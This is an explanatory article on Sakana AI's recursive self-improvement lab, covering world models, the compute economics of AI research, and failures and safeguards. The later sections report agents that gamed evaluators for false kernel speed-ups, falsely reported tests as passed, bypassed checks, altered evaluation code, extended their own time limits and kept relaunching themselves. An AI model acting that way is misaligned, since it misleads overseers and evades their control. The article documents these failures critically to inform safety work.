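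Ha became interested in world models after hearing Schmidhuber speak in 2016. He applied the idea to a car-racing game and emailed Schmidhuber the results, which led to their joint paper *World Models* (2018). Their agent had three parts:

1. One network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers.
2. A second network, the world model, predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action.
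3. A tiny controller with 867 weights received the compressed frame and the world model's internal state, and chose how to steer, accelerate and brake.

The controller scored 632 on average with only the compressed frames. When it also received the world model's internal state, it scored 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. That state carries information about what is likely to happen next, so the controller could react to a bend before reaching it.

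In a second experiment, the controller learned to dodge fireballs by training only in the world model's predictions of the game, which Ha and Schmidhuber called a dream. At first it learned to exploit errors in the dream, for example by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. In the most predictable version of the dream it survived for 2,086 steps on average, but in the real game it lasted only 193, about as long as an agent moving at random.

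The researchers then made the dream more random, so that its errors were harder to exploit. The controller now survived for only 918 steps in the dream but 1,092 in the real game, where 750 counted as success. A world model is therefore useful for training, but a high score inside it can be a form of reward hacking, so somebody has to check the result in the real environment.

### Linking language models to world models

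Risi and his colleague Stefania Druga said the lab wants to use world models for robots. Large LLMs are slow to choose a robot's next action. Risi said that robots also fail to follow their instructions in 18% to 28% of the tasks they complete. For example, a robot might put a cup on the right shelf but pick it up in a way the user had forbidden.

In the lab's design, a small vision-language model proposes several plans. The world model predicts where each plan would lead over the next few steps, whether it is feasible, why it might fail and how close it would bring the robot to its goal. The system discards most plans and tries the rest on a real robot. The results help train the vision-language model.

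The lab intends to accept an improvement only if tests on a physical robot support it. It also wants to check that the gain is statistically sound, recurs in repeated tests and carries over to new tasks. This is a sensible response to the problem Ha and Schmidhuber found in 2018. But physical tests are slow and expensive, so the world model saves money only if it rejects bad plans without rejecting many good ones.

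So far the lab has run only early experiments. With the AI Robot Association, a Japanese organization, it tested a control model on a simulated robot arm. At first the arm could not open a drawer or put anything inside. The researchers repeatedly showed the controller its failures, and it learned to do both. They have not yet tested it on a real arm. In another project, on robots that change shape to suit a task, the team has completed one simple loop from real video to simulation and back to a physical robot.

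These experiments improve the controller. To make the process recursive, the lab wants the Agentic Scientist to improve the world model too and use results from the physical world in its next round of research. Risi presented this as a plan, and in the published talk he reported no experiment that connects all the parts.

### What Schmidhuber adds

On 24 September 2026, Sakana AI announced Schmidhuber's appointment as chief scientific advisor. The role is part-time, so he keeps his existing positions and will visit Tokyo regularly. Sakana AI says he will help guide the RSI Lab, and writes on its company page that he directs research toward RSI and "physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world.

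Schmidhuber's most specific suggestion concerns planning. Someone planning a trip from Tokyo to Paris thinks of calling a taxi, reaching the airport and checking in, without simulating each hand movement needed to pick up the phone. A simple world model that predicts every moment wastes computation on such details. In 2015, he proposed a controller that learns to query the world model instead of using it to simulate every step. The controller sends lists of numbers to the model's internal units and uses the responses to decide what to do, much as a person learns which prompts get useful answers from an LLM.

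Ha said at the symposium he was surprised how little of this kind of novelty had appeared since 2018. Robotics researchers still mostly run a new set of simulations for every plan. Schmidhuber was more cautious about the pace of physical AI, saying that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years but robots are only three to five times better than they were 30 years ago.

The appointment announcement is more optimistic, predicting that world models will let Japanese industry deploy robots "without costly real-world trial and error". Risi's design still depends on such trials, although it should need fewer.

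### The search for a different kind of AI

The Frontier Intelligence Group starts from the possibility that improving today's models will not be enough. Sakana AI points out that current systems state false information confidently, do badly in truly new situations and use a lot of energy. Llion Jones, the company's chief technology officer, has argued that the success of the transformer now discourages the kind of free research that produced it.

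The group consists of researchers inside the company. It meets regularly to discuss unusual ideas, invites outside researchers and gives its members time for projects that may fail. It encourages members to choose work that nobody else would do, and does not expect every project to raise a benchmark score.

Its members' projects look quite different from Sawara. In Continuous Thought Machines, each artificial neuron processes its own recent inputs, and the network represents information partly by how groups of neurons synchronize. Another project trained networks of up to 1,000 layers with a form of predictive coding, which uses only local updates instead of backpropagation. A third, with NVIDIA, made LLMs faster and more energy-efficient by activating only the neurons needed for each step.

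A self-improvement loop might never find such ideas. The group expects that a new approach may at first perform worse than the methods it could eventually replace. Neural networks took decades to overtake their rivals. A loop that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates would discard such an approach early. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's gives weaker candidates another chance, but 80 rounds of small edits take far less time than decades of research.

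Lange sees the group as a model for automated research. He compared today's systems to "hyperparameter tuning on steroids" because they can rewrite code but explore a narrower range of ideas than people do. He wants future AI Scientists to develop their own expertise in different fields and follow interesting hypotheses that don't immediately raise a score. To build them, the lab would need an evaluator that can recognize a promising idea before it works well.

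## Can self-improvement succeed with modest computing power?

Sakana AI wants its RSI Lab to build the most sample-efficient self-improving system, not the one that uses the most computing power. In the lab's launch announcement, Sakana AI writes that the gains should compound "on national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets", where hyperscale refers to the largest cloud and AI companies. The company describes Japan's computing power as large by world standards but modest compared with theirs.

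A laboratory that can run only a few experiments has a strong reason to get better at choosing them. If it succeeds, it learns more from every later experiment, including experiments on how to choose experiments, so the gains compound. Methods also spread more easily than data centres. Sakana AI's lab has promised to publish openly, and a university or government that could never buy a giant cluster could copy an efficient method and build the AI it needs.

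The company compares this to Japanese manufacturing, which it says succeeded by redesigning the factory floor rather than through abundant natural resources. At the October symposium, according to Sakana AI's account, Ha described research from about ten years ago in which he asked an AI to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. When he also required it to keep the robot's body and energy use as small as possible, it produced a little robot that walked like an insect. When he removed all limits, it produced a giant with no brain that fell over toward the goal.

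Ha's limits applied to the robot, though, not to the computing power of the search that designed it. A company with a hundred times the computing power could set the same limits and try a hundred times as many robots. The largest laboratories can also copy any efficient method that Sakana AI publishes. Efficient methods reduce the computing power needed to take part in this research, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap between small laboratories and the largest ones.

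### What a run costs

The lab's founding projects have cost little by the standards of the AI industry:

| System | What the run covered | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Squared | About 100 candidate losses, each tested by training an LLM with 7 billion weights | Not known |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 rounds on SWE-bench | $22,000 |
| ShinkaEvolve | One mathematical problem, in the comparison with simple sampling | $20 |
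| ALE-Agent | One four-hour contest, with 4,773 LLM calls | $1,300 |
| Digital Red Queen | One series of Core War rounds | Not known |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 83 papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $750, or $9 per paper |
| The AI Scientist, second version | One paper | $140 |

A university department could afford any of the runs whose price is known. But these prices exclude salaries, and most of them probably exclude earlier failed attempts.

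ALE-Agent's win cost little for a company but a lot for a four-hour contest. The agent made about 20 LLM calls a minute, at an average of 27 cents each. The win shows that a small company can afford a lot of inference, but it does not support the launch announcement's claim that ALE-Agent won without using more of it.

### Few samples can still need a lot of compute

Sample efficiency measures how many candidates a search needs, not the compute behind each one. Every LLM call in these searches uses a model that another company trained at great expense. Customers pay only a small part of that expense, which is why a $20 search is possible. The cheap runs in the table therefore show what improvement costs once a strong model exists. They give little indication of what it would cost to produce such a model, which the lab's long-term plan requires it to do repeatedly.

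Testing candidates can cost far more than the language model calls that generate them. ShinkaEvolve's search for a load-balancing loss needed only 30 rounds, but the evaluator had to train a model with 556 million weights on 2 billion tokens for each candidate. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so each candidate took at most 6.7 × 10^18 operations. The true number is lower because this was a Mixture-of-Experts model. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do all 30 training runs in six days. Renting the chip at $2 an hour would cost about $280.

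If the lab wanted to test 30 losses on a model that uses 30 billion weights per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens, each run would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations, or 1.25 million chip-hours, and cost $2.5 million. All 30 would cost $75 million, nearly a fifth of all the money Sakana AI has raised. Both searches use the same number of samples, but the second would cost about 270,000 times as much.

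A sensible lab would test all 30 losses on small models and train only the winner at full size, which would avoid most of this bill. That works if the loss that does best on small models also does best at full size. If it doesn't, the lab needs large experiments, and better ideas can only partly replace them.

### Can research labour replace compute?

Economists have a standard way to describe this problem. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort, F, as the product of two inputs: research compute, K, and research labour, L, which can come from people or from AI. They combine the inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

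F = ( γ·K^r + (1 − γ)·L^r )^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

The constant γ (gamma) sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing laboratory will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas function.

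Suppose γ is 0.5 and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so F is 1. AI then multiplies the laboratory's research labour by 100, while the laboratory's compute stays the same.

- **Substitutes (σ = 2).** Here r is 0.5, and F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5², or about 30. More labour always helps, and there is no ceiling.
- **Complements (σ = 0.5).** Here r is −1, and F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. Unlimited labour could never raise F above 2, because researchers would be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

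The same formula shows what a shortage of compute would do to a smaller laboratory. Imagine one with the same research labour as a large rival but a hundredth of the compute:

| σ | Research effort, where the rival has 1 | Labour it would need to match the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 3.6 times as much |
| 1 | 0.10 | 100 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | No amount is enough |

Sakana AI's bet on modest computing power looks good in the first row and hopeless in the last. Even the first row slightly overstates its prospects, because AI researchers also run on chips, so 3.6 times as much AI labour means more spending on inference.

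Whitfill and Wu also use σ to ask when better algorithms could set off runaway growth without new chips. In their model, algorithm quality, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. The exponent φ (phi) measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows with A.

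If σ is above 1, runaway growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a limit, so runaway growth requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find that implausible, because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, for example, progress would run away if compute and labour were substitutes, and slow down if they were complements.

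### Two opposite estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

They then measured compute by the number of experiments at close to full size that it could support. These experiments need more compute as models grow, so a laboratory may own more chips and still be unable to run more of them. By this measure, compute became more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra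 researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of possible full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The Epoch AI estimate that Akiba cited suggests a very different ratio, with only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute going to final training runs. The estimate of σ would be affected if the true ratio changed over time, but not if the assumed ratio was off by the same amount every year.

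Later work has not resolved the disagreement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings on σ inconclusive and suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute teams receive and measure the effect. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks that only people can do now, but deliberately leaves out shortages of experimental compute. AI companies may provide better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI.

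### Do lessons from small models carry over?

The second way of counting compute is somewhat encouraging for Sakana AI. If a lab has a hundredth of its rival's compute and its model needs a hundredth as much to train, it can run as many full-size experiments as the rival. Sawara Small gives Sakana AI this advantage, but the experiments teach it how to improve small models, not necessarily large ones.

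Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that better pre-training algorithms saved more compute at large scale. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the scale of the leading models. Over five years, those rates would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 8 for small models and 98 for large ones.

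Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A laboratory with a T of 10 can raise its model's capability from 20 to 100 by improving A from 2 to 10. Raising A further, even to 1,000, leaves capability at 100. A rival with a T of 100 could reach 10,000 with the same algorithms.

But Gundlach's finding may have another explanation, which is probably the best argument for working under constraints. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their employers kept buying more compute and had no reason to look for other kinds. A laboratory that can't scale up does have a reason to look, though it's unknown whether it will find anything. The lab could learn a lot by testing each discovery at several model sizes and publishing whether the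 gain grows or shrinks. ShinkaEvolve's load-balancing loss still helped in a model about five times as large, which is encouraging, but leading models are far larger still.

Searches that use little computing power also tend to work on the parts of AI development that need little of it to test, such as making a calculation run faster. The room for improvement in those parts can run out. If a calculation already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. And if training has two stages that each cost $1 million, making one of them 100 times cheaper lowers the total from $2 million to $1.01 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of uneven help from AI to cause spurts of progress that stall unless AI also improves the stages that are harder to test.

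### How fast are the largest laboratories moving?

The models that Sakana AI can rent are improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

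AI models do less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters more to Sakana AI than to its larger rivals, because a laboratory with little compute depends on choosing the right experiments. Models may be getting better at this too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models.

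The large laboratories report heavy use of AI in their own research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Their research output did not necessarily grow as much, because coding is only part of the job. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Google's best-documented example is still AlphaEvolve, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

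The most thorough outside check was at Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

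Readers have to take some of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The analysis of bottlenecks was the part most relevant to a laboratory with less compute, but Anthropic redacted that too, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

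The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the findings very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level they had forecast for five months later in their scenario "AI 2027". They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

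### Did Anthropic's speed-up need more compute?

If Anthropic sped up with AI labour alone, Sakana AI has reason to hope that it can do the same. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour that would take. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, as in a Cobb–Douglas function with γ = 0.5. If experimental compute stays the same, labour has to grow by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times.

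This is only the amount needed to start. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the present figure at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Such reports are often too high, but this one is close to Cotra's figure. Sakana AI's researchers can't use those models until they are publicly released.

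Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become a limit later. The CES example supports this, because if labour and compute are complements with a σ of 0.5, labour alone could at most double research effort, and Cotra's calculation requires a doubling or tripling.

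However, this conclusion depends on experimental compute having played only a small part. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but compute used for experiments is a separate question. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. His model treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. After allowing for the extra compute, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

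Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure is uncertain too. But his argument is reasonable, and it makes Anthropic a poor precedent for self-improvement on a fixed budget. A company that can't buy the extra chips would get only the smaller gain.

### How strong does the loop have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in training compute or human staff. This is close to the situation in which Sakana AI hopes to succeed. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers:

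1. How much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. How much research effort grows when the index rises by one point.
3. How many points the index rises when algorithms improve. This is about 6.5 for each unit of growth on a logarithmic scale.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1, so the second number has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the whole research effort about 15% more productive.

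The best available estimate is lower, at 9% per point. It is based on a report by Anthropic's engineers that Claude had made them four times as productive over a period in which the index rose by 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. With this estimate, the product is about 0.6, so each round of improvement leads to a smaller one. They made the estimate in September 2026, before METR's findings, and expect the figure to rise as models get better.

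A large company can keep accelerating without passing this test because it has a second loop, through the market. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, which leads to better models. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. That is almost 200 times as much as Sakana AI has raised since its founding. Sakana AI also sells products and can attract investors, but its market loop is much weaker, so it depends more on the research loop.

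### What favours a smaller laboratory

Training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By one estimate, the compute needed for pre-training falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $370,000 in three years, even if chips didn't get cheaper.

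Small teams can also do more than they used to, as the Mendel Gödel Machine and the $28 search for circle packings showed. Agents now do much of the coding and tuning that once required a larger staff, and the lab can download open-weight models without paying for pre-training.

These trends make it easier to reach today's level of AI, but the leading laboratories benefit from them too, and they keep buying more compute. Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. If that continued, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute would fall behind by a factor of about 20 in two years, even if its algorithms were just as good.

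A hospital system or a factory needs a model that does its job well, even if better models exist. Sakana AI's hope that more countries can build the AI they need is therefore much more plausible than the idea that a small laboratory could overtake the largest ones. Self-improvement on small models would help those countries even if each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

### How much help Japan offers

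The lab also expects to benefit from public investment. Sakana AI says in its announcement that Japan's national strategy for AI infrastructure "provides institutional support", but does not name an amount. In February 2024, the industry ministry chose the company for the first round of GENIAC, a programme that helps foundation model developers pay for compute.

Two months later, the ministry announced subsidies of up to 72.5 billion yen (about $470 million at the time) for five companies building AI supercomputers in Japan. In November 2024, the government announced a much larger plan to support chips and AI with more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) by fiscal 2030. That sum includes support for chip manufacturing, so the help available to AI laboratories is much smaller.

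The supercomputer subsidies are a better guide to scale. If the government had spent all that money on renting chips instead, it could have paid for nearly 190 of the $2.5 million training runs in the earlier example. That would be plenty for a national programme to train mid-sized models and test new methods on them, but the subsidies amount to less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

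## How do these systems go wrong, and what safeguards has the lab promised?

When Sakana AI launched the RSI Lab, it admitted that its earlier self-improving systems had failed in three ways: "evolutionary loops that drift off-distribution", changes that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

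A search drifts off-distribution when it moves toward candidates unlike those its evaluator can judge, so the scores become unreliable. In 2018, for example, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to seek out situations that the world model predicted wrongly. A change fails in deployment when the benchmark leaves out something that matters in use. DiscoPOP did well at the one setting used in its search but failed at others. In reward hacking, an agent takes a shortcut. These failures overlap, since a shortcut usually passes the benchmark and then fails in use.

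The announcement doesn't identify the systems that failed or how often they did. The company's papers and public statements describe several cases.

### How a loop passes on an error

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 test tasks and writes 100 new versions of itself. Of these, 95 work properly and solve between 40 and 60 tasks. The other five solve only 45 each but score 65, because a gap in the evaluator adds 20 points. The search keeps the ten highest scorers as parents, so the five flawed versions make up half of the parents despite being only 5% of the candidates.

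Each parent then has ten children, which for simplicity perform exactly as it did. Fifty of the 100 children score 65 because of the gap, and no child without the flaw scores above 60, so all ten of the next parents have the flaw. After two rounds, the recorded score has risen from 50 to 65, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 50 to 45. The search has also discarded versions that could solve 60.

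Any search that selects by score can keep a flawed version that scores well, even if the search is only for ways to pack circles. The damage can spread further in a self-improving loop because the flawed version also writes the next edits. If it reports success without checking, it will misjudge those edits too. An archive lets the search return to an earlier version without the flaw, but only after someone has identified the flawed versions.

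Longer searches also have more chances to find a gap. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits it, a search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including one, and a search of 5,000 has more than a 99% chance. A search that needs fewer candidates may therefore be safer as well as cheaper. But a stronger LLM may find gaps far more often than it would by chance.

Researchers can measure reward hacking by comparing the score that guides an agent with one it never sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for three leading LLMs in five agent designs, using the tests available to them for the first score and a separate set of realistic tasks for the second. If only the first score rises, the agent is getting better at passing the tests without getting better at the work they are meant to measure.

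### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI's best-documented case of reward hacking involves the AI CUDA Engineer, a project missing from the list of achievements in the lab's launch announcement. The company presented this agent in February 2025. It writes kernels, which are small programs that carry out operations on NVIDIA's chips, by translating code from PyTorch, a standard neural network library. It then uses program evolution to make the kernels faster. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so the project was an attempt to use AI to improve AI development.

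Sakana AI claimed that the system translated more than 90% of operations successfully and beat PyTorch's own version about 75% of the time. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. It also reports that some kernels turned out to be bogus when an outside user examined them. The system had exploited gaps in the evaluator, which credited it with false speed-ups.

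Sakana AI acknowledged this, said the system had found other exploits too, and apologized to readers for its "oversight". Its statement, in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, also promised a revised paper. Ha said the system had "cheated" and that the real gain was closer to 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% gain means twice as fast, far below the 10× at the low end of the original claim.

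In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that their system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for LLM-written kernels. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with known problems. These figures came from new experiments rather than a rescoring of the February results, but 1.49 falls within the range Ha had given.

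A few false results can distort an average like this. Some kernels in the new run had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. If 197 tasks have an average speed-up of 1.49 times and three others each show a false speed-up of 120 times, the average for all 200 is 3.27 times, while the median hardly changes.

Reward hacking may not explain the whole difference. Lange and colleagues cite METR's finding that about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks have problems, including some that compare new kernels with inefficient PyTorch code. That comparison would exaggerate the speedup from even a legitimate kernel.

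The team built a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench. KernelBench had tested each kernel on only one input configuration, whereas robust-kbench uses several, varies the starting conditions and measures speed in more than one way. On its tasks, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch when calculating a network's output. Gains were smaller for the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights during training.

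LLMs also screened the kernels before the team tested them on real chips. Separate checkers for compilation, memory access and numerical errors correctly judged about 82%, 80% and 73% of kernels, respectively, compared with about half for guessing. The team tuned each checker on only 30 kernels. The checkers are accurate enough to save time on the chips but not to replace the final test, which the team kept.

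The episode also helped other researchers. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's improved version of the original benchmark, credits Sakana AI among the groups that helped reveal KernelBench's strengths and limitations. An outsider could find the false results because the company had published the kernels, which is good evidence that openness works as a safeguard. But the outsider found them only after the company had announced them, so openness was no substitute for checking the results first.

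### False test reports and extended time limits

Some Darwin Gödel Machine agents reported that their code had passed tests that were never run. Zhang and colleagues found that these false reports stayed in an agent's record of its work, and the agent then continued as if its changes were sound. A false report alone could not raise the agent's score on SWE-bench, because the benchmark runs its own tests, but it could lead the agent to submit broken code.

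The researchers then tried to use the system to fix this problem, with a score that rewarded agents for avoiding false reports. Some agents bypassed the check instead, so the score improved while the problem remained. The researchers could trace this because the system keeps the code and history of every version. The agents also ran under time limits and in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

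Lange and colleagues recall that the first AI Scientist edited its code to extend its own time limit. The result of an experiment that ran past the original limit was no longer comparable with results from experiments that kept to it. In another run, according to Lu and colleagues, the system's code kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. They recommended strict sandboxing, with restricted internet access and storage.

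In both projects, the agents could edit something people relied on to control or judge them. An evaluator or time limit is much safer on a separate system that the agent can't change. This separation is easy to arrange when an agent edits only its scaffold, but it gets harder as the loop includes more of the development process, because the lab plans to have agents benchmark and verify the models they run on.

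### Changes that only people noticed

The Agentic Scientist has more checks than its predecessors, but they didn't catch agents changing the evaluation procedure in its fine-tuning study. This happened in two of the three runs that used a coding agent called Pi with the LLM Kimi K3. The changes raised the reported accuracy without improving the training method, and the altered programs passed both the evaluator and the rubrics. The researchers found the changes only by checking by hand. They also found similar changes in runs from another part of the study.

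The researchers excluded the altered programs from their comparison, and Pi still reached high scores faster and more consistently than the other agents. If nobody had checked, the search could have used an altered program as the starting point for later work.

Whether this was cheating is debatable, because the agent was told to improve the training algorithm but not explicitly told to leave the evaluation alone. The behavior would harm a self-improving loop either way, since selection depends on the score, whatever the reason for it.

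Manual audits work best if people check the winners. In the earlier example, auditing ten of the 100 versions at random would miss all five flawed ones 58% of the time, while auditing the ten highest scorers would mean examining all five. This is also practical, because the number of winners need not grow with the length of the search.

A subtler problem in the same release involves the optimizer that the system designed for training simulated robots. One of the optimizer's features can widen the search again after it has narrowed. This feature never operates in the 50-generation runs used to train the optimizer, but it can in longer runs, such as the 2,000-generation robot test that guided the Agentic Scientist's choices. Lange and colleagues take this as a sign that the test influenced the design. No rule prohibited that, but tailoring the design to one robot may partly explain why it did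 worse than the standard method on some others.

Reward hacking is also common outside Sakana AI. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes many cases this year that look deliberate. It also reproduces a 2025 METR test in which the prompt asked for a solution without shortcuts because researchers would use the result. The reported rate of reward hacking was still 70%. Newer models may behave differently, but the test shows that asking a model not to take shortcuts can be a weak safeguard.

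Reading a model's written reasoning can catch some of these cases. MIRI cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so a monitor that looks only for such statements would miss the other 28%. Sakana AI's agents mostly run on other companies' LLMs and can inherit reward hacking from them.

### The promises and the record since June

In the launch announcement, Sakana AI promises that the lab will "publish openly, including negative results" and build verifiable safeguards into its loops from the start. The announcement does not define a verifiable safeguard. A useful definition would require safeguards that outsiders can test, such as an evaluator that the agent provably can't edit or a complete log of the agent's changes.

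The lab has a reasonable record on open publication so far. Sakana AI released the Agentic Scientist's code, and Lange and colleagues report the altered evaluations, the training runs that broke down and the lack of benefit from adding more workers, which are the kind of negative results the lab promised to publish. The record on the AI CUDA Engineer is less complete. Sakana AI lists a follow-up post in Japanese, but its web page for the revised paper gives only the new abstract and doesn't mention the original claims or the apology.

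The Agentic Scientist also has some concrete safeguards. It runs experiments in containers, which separate them from the rest of the computer. The agent that audits a paper works on a read-only copy of the files, so it can't change the evidence it is checking. Outsiders can inspect these safeguards in the code, but they did not prevent the altered evaluations.

Lange and colleagues suggest several improvements:

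- Turn the rubrics into automatic tests where possible, and check those tests for reward hacking.
- Use reviewers from several families of LLMs, since a model may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews.
- Choose the final tests before the search begins.
- Repeat the experiments behind each claim independently.

These are proposals for future work, and the lab has given no date for them.

Judging by the titles of its blog posts, Sakana AI had not announced a safety policy for the RSI Lab by 4 December 2026. The launch announcement does not specify which results would make the lab stop a loop, who has the authority to stop it, or whether anyone outside the company checks the safeguards. Sakana AI intends its research on collective intelligence partly to make self-improvement safer, but that research does not determine who makes these decisions.

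The nearest thing to a safety organization is the Security Research Group, which Sakana AI announced on 20 November 2026. The group will study how AI can defend computer systems and how to keep AI itself secure and safe. Its research questions include how to limit an agent's authority to its task, how to trace why it acted, and how to check automated repairs against "criteria the automation itself cannot rewrite". Good answers would help the RSI Lab, whose agents have repeatedly found ways around their checks.

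However, the announcement gives the group no role in overseeing the RSI Lab. The company describes the group as independent and separate from its commercial business, but Ha leads it with Akihiro Umegai, the chief of security research. The RSI Lab also works directly with Ha, so the group would not be a fully independent check even if it gained authority over the lab.

The group is still defining its release policy, but for now it plans to share research papers, benchmarks and defensive guides, and to withhold material that attackers could use directly. The RSI Lab will probably need a similar exception to its promise of openness, because it wants to apply self-improvement to cybersecurity, including systems that find and exploit weaknesses in software.

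### Should more people have self-improving AI?

The documented failures at Sakana AI produced false results and wasted computing time, but none is known to have caused serious harm. Critics of recursive self-improvement worry about much more capable systems. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, people have less time to find a flaw before the system passes it on to the next version. A system that can deceive its evaluators might also be able to hide the flaw.

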